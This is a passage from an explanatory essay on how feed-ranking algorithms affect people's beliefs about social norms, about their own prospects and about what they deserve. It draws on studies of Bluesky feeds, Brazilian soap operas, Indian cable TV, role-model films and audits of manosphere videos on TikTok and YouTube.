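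A reviewer also questioned the number of statistical tests. The researchers compared the engagement and chronological feeds on seven beliefs, before and after the election, for 14 comparisons in total. With that many, one or two may look significant by chance. One correction is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by 14, so that a result needs a p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the feeds had no effect) below about 0.0036. The increase in expected disapproval before the election is still significant, with a p-value under 0.001. The lower estimate of toxic posts has a p-value of 0.005 and narrowly misses the threshold, which is another reason to be cautious about the engagement group's apparent gain in accuracy.

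Of the 2,000 people who enrolled, 1,834 ever opened their assigned feed and 1,475 completed the experiment. The chronological feed lost the largest share of the people who opened it (21.8 percent), and the diversified feed lost the smallest (17.2 percent). If the most easily bored users left the chronological feed, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable. But the difference in dropout rates was small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers got similar results when they included people who had taken part less.

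The experiment found no significant change in behaviour, but this is weak evidence that behaviour stayed the same. For most kinds of post, the data rule out only drops in engagement of more than about 50 to 70 percent and increases of more than about 100 to 175 percent. If the engagement feed had made people 50 percent more likely to share outrage, the experiment might not have detected it.

Bluesky's users also lean left, and eight weeks is short compared with the years of viewing that interested Gerbner. Most of the questions were about Bluesky itself. A person can believe that Bluesky is full of insults and still think her neighbours are polite, so we can learn little from these results about what people consider normal in the rest of their lives.

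### Accuracy and agreement

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) tests whether what a feed shows changes what its readers believe, though it covers political and social topics instead of norms. Nearly 500 people first reacted to short posts that argued for a position. The researchers used these reactions to build feeds under several ranking rules, then showed the feeds to about 1,000 other people, who stated their beliefs before and after reading.

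*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that people rated feeds with personalised engagement ranking most favourably, finding the posts interesting, insightful and of high quality. Yet the people who read these feeds ended up with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than those who had any of the other rankings. This is a problem for the idea that platforms could fix feeds by asking users which posts are good, because users can find a post insightful without knowing that it misled them.

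Two alternatives did better on some topics. Bridging-based ranking sometimes brought people's beliefs closer together. "Intelligence-based" ranking, which favours posts that had moved earlier readers towards the truth, sometimes made beliefs more accurate, particularly on questions with a factual answer. A platform could use intelligence-based ranking only where it already knew the answers to enough questions to learn which posts helped, and many political disputes have no agreed answer.

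The participants read a small feed that the researchers had built and reported their beliefs straight afterwards, so they had little chance to check a claim, hear a friend's objection or forget what they had read. The Bluesky users had a week of ordinary life between surveys, which may be one reason ranking affected their beliefs less clearly.

### A rare way of life that looks common

The misperceptions discussed so far mostly concern hostility, but a false belief about what is normal need not be harmful. Suppose one couple in a hundred chooses to live in separate homes. A woman who would like to live this way watches a few videos by such couples, and soon they make up a fifth of the couples in her feed. She comes to believe that about one couple in five lives apart.

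Her belief is as wrong as many of the estimates in the experiments, and it meets the definition of norm misperception, but it is hard to say what harm it does her. She had thought she was odd for wanting her own front door, and now she doesn't. Her beliefs about approval may even have become more accurate. If she used to think most people would disapprove of the arrangement, when most don't care, friendly comments under the videos could correct that, even while the number of videos misled her about how common the arrangement is.

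A representative feed would show her one such couple in a hundred. She would get an accurate idea of how common these couples are, but much less company. People often use feeds to find others who are rare where they live, and a feed can help with this only by showing far more of them than a random sample would. She could have both accuracy and company if the app showed how unusual these couples are, or if she understood that it had picked the videos for her.

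The same error could matter more to someone else. A letting agent who made it might buy too many one-bedroom flats. A man who disapproves of the arrangement and argues under every video might be shown just as many, and conclude that marriage is collapsing. His estimate would be no less accurate than hers, but he might become hostile to people who have done nothing to him. If the videos showed extreme dieting instead of separate homes, the woman's new sense that she was normal could be dangerous, because she might copy what she saw.

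Norm misperception is the gap between how common people think something is and how common it actually is. The harm it does depends on how people act on the mistaken belief. A critic who shows that a feed makes something look ten times as common as it is has found a real distortion, but still has to explain who is worse off for believing it.

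## Beliefs about what is possible

A boy in a fishing village who watches a violin maker's video learns that people still earn a living making violins. If the violin maker left school at 16 and grew up somewhere similar, the boy may decide that someone like him could do it too. He may also conclude that he would probably succeed if he tried. Each of these beliefs needs different evidence. One genuine example proves that it can be done, and an example of someone with similar advantages and obstacles is some evidence that he could do it. To judge his chances, he would also have to hear from people who trained as violin makers and gave up, and they have little reason to post about it.

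### Aspirations as a skill

An aspiration is a future that a person wants and treats as within reach. In *The Capacity to Aspire*, the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai (2004) describes aspiring as an ability that people develop through practice, and compares it to using a map. A well-off teenager who wants to be a lawyer probably knows one, knows which exams come first, and has watched a cousin try another route. A poorer teenager may want it just as much but know of fewer careers and fewer ways into them. Appadurai attributes this difference to having fewer chances to experiment, not to lower intelligence, and says it leaves poor people with "a more brittle horizon of aspirations".

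Appadurai's main example is an alliance of housing activists in Mumbai. Its members saved small sums together every day, and poor women from its groups met women from similar groups abroad to compare what had worked. The alliance also won a contract to build community toilets on a scale the city had reserved for private developers and government bodies. Appadurai thinks the members became better at planning a future by carrying out plans. If he is right, a thirty-second video can show someone a new possibility but can't give them practice in planning for it. A violin maker who explains how he found an apprenticeship, and what he lived on in the meantime, gives the boy more useful information than one who films only the finished instruments.

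### The aspirations window and gap

In *Aspirations, Poverty and Economic Change* (2003), the economist Debraj Ray developed Appadurai's idea in a form that economists could test. He used the term "aspirations window" for the people whose lives someone draws on when setting goals. People usually draw on those they consider similar to themselves, partly because the experience of similar people is more informative. A poor student might ignore a rich graduate's salary, for instance, because she suspects that family contacts explain it. The window also depends on whom a person can see. Ray cites the sociologist William Julius Wilson, who argued that when successful people leave the inner city, the young people still living there no longer see them. A feed could show those young people the lives of people who left.

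Ray then defined the aspirations gap as

gap = (standard of living aspired to − current standard of living) ÷ standard of living aspired to

with a gap of zero for anyone who already has what they aspire to. In his account, people make an effort if it narrows the gap by enough to justify the cost.

Suppose a shop assistant earns £20,000 a year and could take a course that would raise her pay to £25,000. The course is hard work, so she will take it only if it narrows her gap by at least 10 percentage points.

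| Income she aspires to | Gap now | Gap after the course | Reduction | Takes the course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £21,000 | 5% | 0% | 5 points | No |
| £25,000 | 20% | 0% | 20 points | Yes |
| £40,000 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5 points | Yes |
| £100,000 | 80% | 75% | 5 points | No |

If she aspires to £21,000, she has little to gain, and if she aspires to £100,000, the course hardly brings her closer. Ray concludes that people benefit most from seeing others who are somewhat better off, with a chain of such steps leading up to the richest. A feed that showed her supervisors, buyers and shop owners could supply those steps. If it showed her only millionaires, she might become frustrated instead of resigned.

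Ray's prediction that a large gap discourages people depends on how he measures the gap. If the shop assistant cared about the distance in pounds, the course would bring her £5,000 closer to £100,000, just as it would to £40,000, and she would be equally willing to take it. Evidence is therefore needed on how people experience a distant goal. *Aspirations Failure and Formation in Rural Nepal* found the pattern that Ray predicted. Investment in the future rose with people's aspirations up to a point, then fell when the gap became too large. But this is a correlation, and people with very large gaps may invest little because they have no money to invest.

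Ray and Genicot's *Aspirations and Inequality* later developed a fuller model in which people's investments change their society, and so change what the next person aspires to. Something similar could happen on a feed if a viewer who takes the course then posts about it.

### A career seen through its successes

Suppose 10,000 people try to become travel photographers and ten succeed, a success rate of 0.1 percent. If a woman interested in the career sees each success in her feed 500 times as often as each failure, she sees 10 × 500 = 5,000 stories of success for every 9,990 stories of failure. About a third of the stories she sees are successes.

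In general,

odds of success in the feed = k × true odds of success

where k is how many times more often she sees each success than each failure.

| k | Share of stories that are successes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 4.8% |
| 500 | 33% |

Ranking may not be the only reason success stories are overrepresented. If successful photographers post about their careers 50 times as much as people who gave up, success stories would make up 4.8 percent of these posts even in a chronological feed. If ranking then gave each success story ten times the audience, their share of views would rise to 33 percent.

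Suppose that trying would cost her £20,000 in lost earnings and that success would be worth £1 million. Trying pays on average only if her chance of success is above 2 percent. She would try if she took either the ranked feed or the chronological feed at face value, so in this example ranking makes her error much larger without changing her decision.

She could correct for the selection, since most people know that people who fail rarely post, but she would need a rough idea of k. If she assumed k was 50 when it was really 500, she would put her chance at about 1 percent. That is still ten times too high, but low enough to keep her out of a bad bet.

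Ray made a related point about the news, which reports lottery winners and basketball stars but few ordinary failures. He suggested that stories of easy success could lead many people to work hard for no real reward. The same stories might do little harm when people risk little by trying. For example, someone who wrongly thinks she has a one in three chance of winning a local photography competition loses only an afternoon by entering.

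### People who know the examples are selected

*Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people make this correction. Participants bet on which of two unnamed company founders, a university graduate or a dropout, was more likely to build a "unicorn", a startup worth over a billion dollars. A correct bet could earn a $1 bonus.

Before betting, some participants saw five successful founders who had graduated, some saw five who had dropped out, and some saw no examples. Both sets came from the same five companies, such as Spotify, which a graduate and a dropout started together. The researchers told participants that there were plenty of examples of the other kind, and analysed only the 1,317 people who showed they understood how the examples had been chosen.

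| Examples seen | Share who bet on the graduate |
|---|---|
| Five graduates | 87% |
| None | 47% |
| Five dropouts | 32% |

A bet between two options can exaggerate a change of mind, because a person who is nearly undecided needs only a small push to switch. But about four in five of those who saw examples said they were at least fairly confident. Many also came up with their own reasons, for instance that graduating takes persistence or that dropouts are more creative.

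The experiment concerns which route leads to success, and participants did not estimate how often anyone succeeds. It is therefore strong evidence that people don't correct enough for selected examples, but weaker evidence that success stories make them too optimistic about their own chances. Feeds could easily mislead people about routes too. If every successful photographer in a feed gets up at five in the morning, a viewer may conclude that getting up early leads to success, though the photographers who failed may have got up just as early.

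### Brazilian soap operas and family size

The best evidence that seeing other lives changes people's own choices comes from television. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, studied Brazil, where the average number of children per woman fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991 without any government policy to reduce it. Over the same period, the network Rede Globo spread across the country with its evening soap operas. Across 115 of these soap operas, 72 percent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and 21 percent had one.

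Globo reached different places in different years, so La Ferrara and colleagues could compare fertility changes in areas that had just gained the signal with those elsewhere. The signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about 6 percent (0.6 percentage points). There was no detectable effect on women under 25, but the reduction was 8 percent for those aged 25 to 34 and 11 percent for those aged 35 to 44. This suggests that women stopped having children earlier, rather than starting later. The effect was strongest among poorer and less educated women. La Ferrara (2015), in *Mass Media and Social Change*, compares the overall effect to that of 1.6 more years of schooling. It is still small compared with the halving of national fertility, most of which must have had other causes.

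Globo doesn't seem to have gone first to places where families were already shrinking. The government often awarded broadcasting licences to political allies, and La Ferrara and colleagues found no fall in fertility in an area before the signal arrived. Economists credited the American reality show *16 and Pregnant* with reducing teenage births, until a similar check by David Jaeger and colleagues found the same apparent effect in years before the show started.

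Television could also have lowered fertility simply by keeping couples busy in the evening. Three findings suggest that the stories themselves contributed:

- Parents in areas with the signal were more likely to name their children after characters in that year's novelas.
- The arrival of a rival network, which relied on shows imported from Mexico and the United States, had no significant effect on fertility.
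- Fertility fell more after novelas about people moving up in the world, and among women close in age to the heroines.

The importance of age fits the idea that people learn most from someone like themselves. Viewers who see a similar character come to think of a task as possible and even appealing, according to LSE's *Fighting poverty with soap operas* (2015). But census records contain only births, so they can't show whether a woman in the study discovered that a small family was possible or decided that other people would accept one, which is a belief about norms.

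### Cable television in India

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007) provides direct evidence about attitudes, from a survey of women in 2,700 households, mostly in rural India, conducted each year from 2001 to 2003. Cable television arrived in 21 of the 180 sampled communities during that time. Its most popular serials followed wealthy city families, and many of the women in them ran businesses and controlled money.

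After cable arrived, women reported more freedom to go out and make decisions, became less likely to call wife-beating acceptable, and expressed less preference for sons. Girls' school enrolment rose and fertility fell. Between 45 and 70 percent of the difference between rural and urban areas disappeared within two years. Jensen and Oster recognised that some women might only have learned which answers sounded modern, but births and school enrolment are harder to misreport.

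In *All you need is cable TV?*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019) repeated Jensen and Oster's analysis with the original data and code and got mostly the same results. However, they found no effect on uneducated women, and they identified errors and questionable assumptions in how enrolment had been measured. When they used their own measures, the effects were weaker.

In Brazil, by contrast, the least educated women changed most. In Ray's terms, a rich Mumbai family may have been too distant from an uneducated villager to affect her goals. Globo, however, set its novelas in familiar places and wrote them in everyday language. Nobody has tested this explanation. Iversen and Palmer-Jones also worried that the Indian sample was too small to detect some effects reliably.

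Seeing other lives can also lower expectations. La Ferrara reviews research finding that Albanians who could receive Italian television were more likely to emigrate, while Indonesians with better access to private television were less likely to. She suggests that Albanians may at first have been too pessimistic about life abroad and Indonesians too optimistic. If so, television made both groups' beliefs more accurate. A feed may likewise raise or lower someone's hopes depending on what they believed before.

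### A film before an exam

Researchers can use a stronger design to study a single film. About 1,600 secondary school students in Uganda went to a cinema screening shortly before their national exams, according to the World Economic Forum's *Going to the movies helped these Ugandan students pass their exams* (2017). Half, chosen at random, saw *Queen of Katwe*, about a girl from a Kampala slum who learns chess and gets into a top school. The others saw a film without such a role model.

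*Role models in movies* (Riley, 2021) found that 85 percent of the lower secondary students who had seen *Queen of Katwe* passed their maths exam a week later, compared with 73 percent of the others. Girls and weaker students gained most. In the version published in 2024, Riley adds that girls who saw the film were more likely to stay in education in later years.

The film contains no maths lessons, so it probably made students more confident or more willing to revise. The heroine's success is extremely rare, and a student who used the film to judge their own chances of becoming a chess champion would be badly wrong. But an unrepresentative story can help viewers who apply it to a more achievable goal, and these students had an exam ahead that most could pass with effort.

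### What carries over to feeds

Like the novelas, feeds are entertainment that people watch daily and can follow without reading much. A creator who films herself at home and talks to the camera may seem even more familiar than a novela character.

Personalisation could make such examples more relevant, but a ranking system matches people by what they watch. The boy in the fishing village may get videos that other violin restoration fans liked, and most might feature people with rich parents and a workshop in the garden. His taste in videos may have little to do with the similarities that matter for judging his chances, such as money, schooling and where he lives.

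Other differences make it harder to apply the television results to feeds. Up to 80 million Brazilians watched the same novela, so a woman who wanted fewer children could assume that her husband and neighbours had seen the same small families. Her granddaughter's feed may be full of people who live alone and travel, without anyone else in the house knowing. Television also gave many villages their first regular view of life elsewhere, whereas a teenager who already has a phone may learn less from one more video.

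None of the television or film studies tests ranking. They compare people who had access to a particular channel or film with people who did not, so they show that content can affect choices. The experiments on Twitter and Bluesky compared rankings, but they measured effects on emotions, politics and norms, not on what people thought they could do with their lives. The claim that engagement ranking changes aspirations therefore combines findings from separate studies that ranking changes which lives people see and that seeing those lives can change what people attempt. Researchers could test the claim directly by showing two groups posts from the same pool of stories about a career, ranked by predicted engagement for one group and in random order for the other. They could then ask both groups about the odds of success and check a year later who had applied.

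### Idealised bodies

Social comparison, or judging oneself against other people, is the usual explanation for why pictures of ideal bodies upset viewers. In 2018 Mariska Kleemans and colleagues published an experiment with 144 Dutch girls aged 14 to 18. Each girl saw either ordinary Instagram selfies or versions that the researchers had retouched and reshaped. The girls who saw the altered pictures felt worse about their own bodies afterwards, especially if they often compared themselves with others. The girls noticed the filters but mostly missed the reshaping, and they found the pictures realistic.

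Most of those girls could not tell that the pictures had been altered to show bodies the people in them did not have. Kleemans and colleagues measured how the girls felt about their own bodies, but did not ask whether they thought they could look like the pictures. A girl can dislike her body without believing that she could have a different one. The researchers also chose the pictures themselves, so the experiment shows how altered selfies can affect girls, but not how many a ranking system would show them.

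The false belief that anyone with enough discipline could look like the people in their feed may do more damage than the comparison alone. It gives a girl a reason to diet and to blame herself when the diet fails, which could be dangerous if she is already at risk of an eating disorder. Career advice can mislead in the same way if a creator credits hard work for success that also took luck or family money.

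### Lives that nobody nearby is living

Recommended feeds can show people ways of life they have never heard of and so couldn't search for. A feed of followed accounts can do this only if one of those accounts happens to share an example, while a recommended video can come from a stranger. This advantage over search and subscription is greatest for people whose surroundings offer the fewest examples.

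Online videos can change what gay and transgender teenagers in small towns believe is possible. In 2010 the columnist Dan Savage and his husband, Terry Miller, posted a YouTube video describing their happy adult lives to gay teenagers, and thousands of people added their own videos under the name It Gets Better. A bullied 15-year-old who knows no gay adults may not know that such a life is possible. One truthful video can show that it is, even though contented couples are more likely than lonely people to make one.

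Shelley Craig and Lauren McInroy interviewed 19 young LGBTQ people for a 2014 article. Participants described using online media to find people like themselves and explore who they were before telling anyone offline. These are a small group's own accounts of what helped them, and participants found much of the material by looking for it. The interviews show that such material can matter a great deal to someone, but not how often ranking brings it to young people who would never have looked.

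The same applies to a disabled girl who sees a wheelchair user working as an architect, or a farmer's son who learns that people study soil for a living. The feed may give them a false impression of how common or easy these lives are, and still leave them with a more accurate idea of what is open to them. Ranking won't reliably do this for everyone, because it can overlook small groups with unusual tastes, as Fedorova and colleagues showed.

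### People who do not exist

All of this assumes that the people in the videos are real. In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid published experiments in which 315 participants tried to tell photographs of real faces from AI-generated ones. The participants were right 48 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Image generators have improved a great deal since, and AI can now also produce video of nonexistent people at work.

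A real success story, however unrepresentative, proves that success is possible, but a generated one doesn't. Suppose that all 10,000 travel photographers in the example had failed. If the woman saw each failure once, along with 5,000 generated videos of successful photographers, a third of the stories in her feed would still be successes. Real successes are also limited in number, while anyone can keep generating invented ones in whatever form gets the most engagement. An episode of a Globo novela cost about $125,000 to make. A generated video costs very little, so a company selling a photography course could make a separate heroine for each kind of customer, matched to the customer's age, accent and home town.

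Labelling the videos as AI-generated would tell viewers that the videos prove nothing, but the videos might still influence them. Participants in Lifchits and colleagues' experiment relied on their examples even though they knew someone had picked them. Brazilian viewers knew that novela characters were fictional, but the evidence suggests that the novelas still led them to have smaller families. Both cases differ somewhat from labelled AI videos, because the selected examples were true and viewers follow a novela for months.

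Generated people could also help. A teacher could make a film about an invented engineer who comes from her pupils' district and speaks their language, if no such engineer has yet appeared on screen. The World Economic Forum describes research in which a role model had an effect only if she came from a poor background, so a close match may matter a lot. Pupils could learn something true from the film if it shows what training the job takes and how many people complete it. If it shows only the engineer's house and car, they will learn nothing about their chances but may become more confident about them.

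## Beliefs about what people deserve

A pupil who watches a film about an engineer's house and car may come to think that he could have such things one day, or that he ought to have them. The second belief is about what he deserves, which philosophers call desert.

### Desert, entitlement and expectation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* distinguishes desert from entitlement using the example of a wealthy man with two grandchildren. One is poor and always cared for him, while the other is rich and never treated him with respect. If he leaves his whole fortune to the rich grandchild, that grandchild is legally entitled to it, but the poor one may deserve at least part of it. If the family had always assumed he would split the money equally, both grandchildren would have expected half, regardless of what they deserved or what was in the will.

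People can usually check an entitlement against a law or a contract, and they eventually find out whether an expectation was right. A claim that someone deserves something needs a reason, and people can agree on the claim while disagreeing about the reason. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, an employee works hard, produces a lot, is loyal and needs money because of illness in the family. Everyone may think he deserves a raise without agreeing on which of these facts is the reason. The old McDonald's slogan "You deserve a break today" gives no reason and leaves open who should provide the break. Viewers of a similar motivational post can each supply their own reason, and perhaps someone to blame for what they lack.

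### From lacking something to feeling owed it

Relative deprivation is the resentful sense of having less than one is entitled to, judged by comparison with others. In 1966 the British sociologist W. G. Runciman set out four conditions for it. The table applies them to a man of 25 who rents a room and wants his own flat.

| Runciman's condition | How a feed could affect it |
|---|---|
| He lacks a flat | Posts could persuade him that a rented room is not a proper home |
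| He knows of others who have one | He sees more flat owners of his own age |
| He wants one | He watches tours of attractive flats |
| He thinks he could get one | Creators claim that anyone who saves can buy by 30 |

He could meet all four conditions and just start saving for a flat. To feel that he is owed one, he also has to think it unfair that others own flats and he doesn't, perhaps because their parents paid the deposit. A tour of a flat may therefore affect him very differently from a rant about who is keeping him out of one, and a researcher who only counted posts about property would miss the difference.

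Later research focused on beliefs about fairness. The psychologist Faye Crosby and others reduced the conditions for relative deprivation to two: wanting something one doesn't have and feeling that one deserves it (Walker and Smith, *Relative Deprivation*, 2002). Dropping feasibility as a condition seems right, since a prisoner with no hope of release can still resent a wrongful conviction. It also means a feed could make people more resentful without raising their hopes.

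People's beliefs about what they deserve depend heavily on whom they compare themselves with. Walker and Smith describe a study of American soldiers in the Second World War, in which Black soldiers stationed in the South were more satisfied than those in the North. The soldiers compared themselves with local Black civilians, who were much worse off in the South. Runciman found that people in Britain also made narrow comparisons, and that few of those on low incomes thought others were doing better. *Social Comparisons and Social Order* (Rose, 2006) reports that sociologists came to see narrow comparisons as a major reason why people tolerate inequality. A feed full of strangers' posts could lead people to compare themselves with a wider range of people.

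### The tunnel effect

People can also welcome other people's success. *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973) describes a hypothetical traffic jam in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. When the right lane starts to move, drivers in the left lane cheer up because they expect to move soon. If only the right lane keeps moving, they begin to suspect foul play, and some become angry enough to cross into it illegally. Hirschman called the early good mood the tunnel effect.

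He found signs of it in a 1961 survey of Rio de Janeiro's favelas. Nearly half of the residents said their own situation had got worse over five years, and another three in ten said it was much the same. Yet most thought industrial growth had benefited people like them, and they attributed this almost entirely to the jobs others had found.

Hirschman thought the effect depended on how people explain other people's success. Those who attribute it to luck can hope to be lucky next, while those who see favouritism resent it from the start. Those who attribute it to merit may blame themselves or try harder. If the people who get ahead all belong to another ethnic or religious group, those left behind may never feel hopeful.

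A feed may make other people seem to be getting ahead faster than they are. Suppose one in a thousand people who open an online shop gets rich, and a man with a struggling shop sees a new success in his feed every day. After a year he has seen 365 people do better than he has. Most shop owners are as stuck as he is, and nobody has cheated him, but he may still feel left behind and cheated.

In Hirschman's account, hope can turn to anger simply because time passes. A week-long experiment might therefore detect the hope that success stories create but miss resentment that would appear a year later.

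### Displays of wealth

Surveys from before ranked feeds suggest that people can want a lot without feeling cheated. Rose cites 2003 research by Hamilton in which 61 percent of Britons, and half of households with incomes above £50,000, said they could not afford everything they really needed. Hamilton blamed a growing desire to live like the rich and famous, but Rose doubts that celebrities make people feel deprived. That doubt may apply less to feeds, because viewers may more naturally compare themselves with a creator their own age from the next town than with a film star.

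Displays of wealth can also change what viewers think other people deserve. In an experiment that Rodolfo Leyva published in 2019, 487 British adults briefly looked at either media that celebrated wealth and luxury or neutral material. Those who saw the media about wealth expressed more materialistic attitudes and less support for welfare benefits. Leyva measured attitudes immediately afterwards, so the effect may have faded quickly.

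The best evidence on pay satisfaction comes from experiments that tell people what others earn. David Card and colleagues (2012) told a random group of University of California employees about a newspaper website that listed everyone's salary. Those earning less than the median for similar staff in their department became less satisfied with their pay and more likely to look for another job. Those earning more became no more satisfied. Zoë Cullen and Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2022) corrected employees' beliefs about salaries at a large company in Asia. On average, employees worked harder after learning that managers earned more than they had thought, but less hard after learning that their peers did.

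That difference fits Hirschman's account, because employees may see a manager's salary as what they could earn later and a peer's as evidence of unfairness now. An influencer's sports car could have either effect, depending on whether viewers see its owner as someone whose success they could reach later or as someone no more deserving than they are. But none of these experiments changed how a feed ranked posts, and seeing an accurate list of salaries is very different from seeing post after post of sports cars.

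### Test accounts and gender grievance

The manosphere is a loose network of anti-feminist and male-supremacist groups and influencers, of whom Andrew Tate is the best known. *Recommending Toxicity*, a Dublin City University study by Baker, Ging and Andreasen (2024), tested how readily TikTok and YouTube Shorts recommend manosphere videos to boys and young men. The researchers set up ten accounts on blank phones, five for each platform. Of each five, two searched for ordinary interests such as football and gaming, two searched for manosphere material, and one was a control that didn't seek out any content.

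The researchers went through eight rounds of 50 recommended videos, with a search between rounds. They scrolled past most videos after a few seconds, but watched and liked every one they considered problematic. The table shows the share of recommendations they classed as toxic.

| Account | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, ordinary interests, 16 | 0% | 38% | 88% |
| TikTok, ordinary interests, 18 | 0% | 16% | 64% |
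| TikTok, manosphere, 16 | 2% | 42% | 58% |
| TikTok, manosphere, 18 | 0% | 8% | 76% |
| YouTube Shorts, ordinary interests, 16 | 0% | 8% | 60% |
| YouTube Shorts, ordinary interests, 18 | 6% | 56% | 72% |
| YouTube Shorts, manosphere, 16 | 0% | 70% | 88% |
| YouTube Shorts, manosphere, 18 | 20% | 62% | 78% |

In the final round, videos classed as "toxic" averaged about 72 percent of recommendations on TikTok and 75 percent on YouTube Shorts, slightly below the 76 and 78 percent in the report's summary. The category includes more than misogyny. About a third of all TikTok recommendations in that round were manosphere videos, and another third were right-wing commentary, much of it against transgender people.

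The researchers liked every problematic video, so the later results apply to boys who do the same, and boys who scroll past might see far fewer. The early results are better evidence that such videos reach boys who didn't ask for them. All four accounts with ordinary interests received manosphere videos within 18 minutes, and two YouTube accounts received them before any searches.

The Australian journalist Marc Fennell tried a stricter rule on a single phone, scrolling without liking, clicking or saving anything. Delaney and Rose (2026) report in *Marc Fennell set up a burner phone* that he got fitness tips at first. Within days, creators were telling him that a man without an apartment in Dubai by 30 is a failure, and by the third week, that he had to dominate his woman. He had also carried the phone to a gym, a building site and a boys' school so it could pick up signals from the phones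 there, and he may have lingered on some videos. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audits like these are hard to reproduce and quickly go out of date, so the Dublin percentages may not describe either app today.

### What real feeds contain

B.T.'s *Unge mænd møder kvindefjendsk indhold efter få minutters scrolling* (2026) ("Young men meet misogynist content after a few minutes' scrolling") reports on a Danish study in which eight TikTok test accounts posing as young men received manosphere videos after three minutes on average, and in one case after 21 seconds. The researchers also examined a year of viewing data from 29 real users aged 15 to 22 and identified five or six such videos a week in the average feed. They call this a minimum, and the sample was not representative.

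An average of five or six videos a week is much less than 72 percent of a feed, but the average would be about the same if three of the 29 saw 50 a week and the others saw almost none.

*Inside the manosphere* (2026), by the men's health charity Movember, describes more than 2,000 videos from the TikTok feeds of 142 men aged 16 to 25 in Australia, Britain and the United States. Ordinary material such as sport, fitness and gaming made up 37.7 percent of the videos. Videos that tied manhood to wealth, dominance and toughness made up 4.89 percent, though *We analysed the TikTok history of 142 men*, an article by Fisher, Miller-Idriss and colleagues from the research team, gives the figure as 6 percent. Explicit misogyny, hatred, violence and dangerous health advice together made up 0.87 percent. At that rate, someone who watches 200 videos a day would see about 12 such videos a week.

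Fisher and colleagues describe a journey from gym tutorials to misogyny. They illustrate it with three videos that one man saw on the same day, but that doesn't show that the tutorial led to the other two. To test this, researchers would have to check whether men who watch more gym tutorials are later shown more misogynistic videos than similar men who watch fewer.

### From exposure to grievance

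Denmark's equality minister told reporters that such videos can give boys a "distorted" view of gender. The audits can't test that because they show only what an app offers. *One in three teen boys follows Andrew Tate at least a little* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of American teenage boys in which Tate's followers were more likely to value dominance, toughness and emotional detachment, even after the researchers accounted for the messages boys got from their parents. But boys who already held these values may have been more likely to follow him. These values also concern how men should behave, which is different from believing that men get less than they deserve.

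Boys also choose what to take from these videos. In *So ein gut trainierter Typ* (2026) ("Such a well-trained guy"), a boy called Damian says others admire Tate for how he handles money and women, but Damian adopts only the parts he finds useful.

In the videos that Baker and colleagues watched, influencers claimed that feminism had broken society and that any gain for women was a loss for men. This belief about fairness turns lacking something into a grievance. Because it is about men as a group, a man can accept it even if his own life is going well. Baker and colleagues add that rising house prices and unstable jobs give young people real reasons to be angry, and that men who miss out on what their fathers had may feel robbed of it. A young man may be right that housing policy has treated his generation unfairly but wrong to blame women for it. Incels' belief that women unfairly deny them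 sex is wrong for a different reason, because nobody owes a lonely man sex, though he may deserve kindness.

### Coming to expect less

While some of the videos encouraged men to feel owed something, many others showed off cars and watches, mocked poor people as "brokies" and blamed them for their own poverty. A viewer who believes this and stays poor may conclude that he deserves nothing better. Tate also told men who feel they need therapy that they are useless. Yet philosophers commonly use illness as an example of deserving something without having earned it, since a sick child deserves care and sympathy. A depressed boy who accepts Tate's view might think he deserves neither.

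According to Movember, 27 percent of young men who regularly engage with masculinity influencers say the content can leave them feeling worthless. As with Tate's followers, some may have felt that way before they started watching.

A person can also come to believe that she deserves to be treated badly. Some influencers in the Dublin audit argued that a woman in a relationship should not go out with friends. A girl who sees enough videos like this might decide that she deserved it when her boyfriend shouted at her for going to a party.

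Researchers who look only for resentment will miss cases where people come to expect less, because someone who expects less has less to resent. *Subjective Well-being and the Measurement of Poverty* (Kelly, 2014) draws on interviews with 51 people from low-income families and an analysis of a large survey in Northern Ireland. People often compared themselves with others who were no better off, and this lowered their expectations. Crosby's research found that most women who earned less than their male colleagues compared themselves with other working women, which helps explain why they were not angrier. A feed that lowered people's sense of what they deserve could make them look content in a survey.

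### When the grievance is true

Suppose a home-care worker earns £14 an hour for six hours of visits a day, and nothing for the two hours she spends driving between visits. The law where she lives counts the driving as work and sets a minimum wage of £12 an hour. She is paid £84 a day but is entitled to at least £96. She has never questioned this, because all her colleagues are paid the same way. Then her feed shows her a video of another care worker explaining the rule.

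She becomes angry with her employer and less satisfied with her job, much like the lower-paid staff in California. She would score higher on a questionnaire measuring relative deprivation. But her new belief is true, and she can use it to claim the missing money. If the app had hidden the video, she would have stayed more content and kept losing £12 a day. A change in what people think they deserve is therefore not harmful in itself, even when it makes them unhappy.

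Whether she deserves more than the legal minimum depends on what her work is worth and what similar workers earn. The feed could mislead her about this. If most care workers nearby earn £13 an hour, but the ones in her feed earn £25, she will be right that she is underpaid but will greatly overestimate by how much. She might then turn down an offer of £13 as an insult.

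## Experiments on political opinion and hostility

A care worker who learns that she is underpaid may also change her mind about the minimum wage, or about the party that opposes raising it. Some of the largest experiments on feed ranking have tested for political effects like these, and their main results seem to conflict. Researchers who switched off ranking on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 detected no change in users' political attitudes, but X users' opinions moved to the right when another team switched ranking on for them in 2023.

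The experiments measure opinion, such as whether a war is worth supporting, and affective polarisation, which is warmth towards one's own political party combined with dislike of the other. Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The two outcomes can change separately. For example, someone may come to favour lower immigration without liking Democrats any less.

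### Three meanings of "the effect of the algorithm"

The experiments also make different comparisons. "The effect of the algorithm" can mean at least three things:

- **Turning ranking on:** what changes when someone with a chronological feed gets the ranked one.
- **Turning ranking off:** what changes when someone with a ranked feed gets the chronological one.
- **Replacing the ranking:** what changes when someone gets a feed that ranks posts by a different rule.

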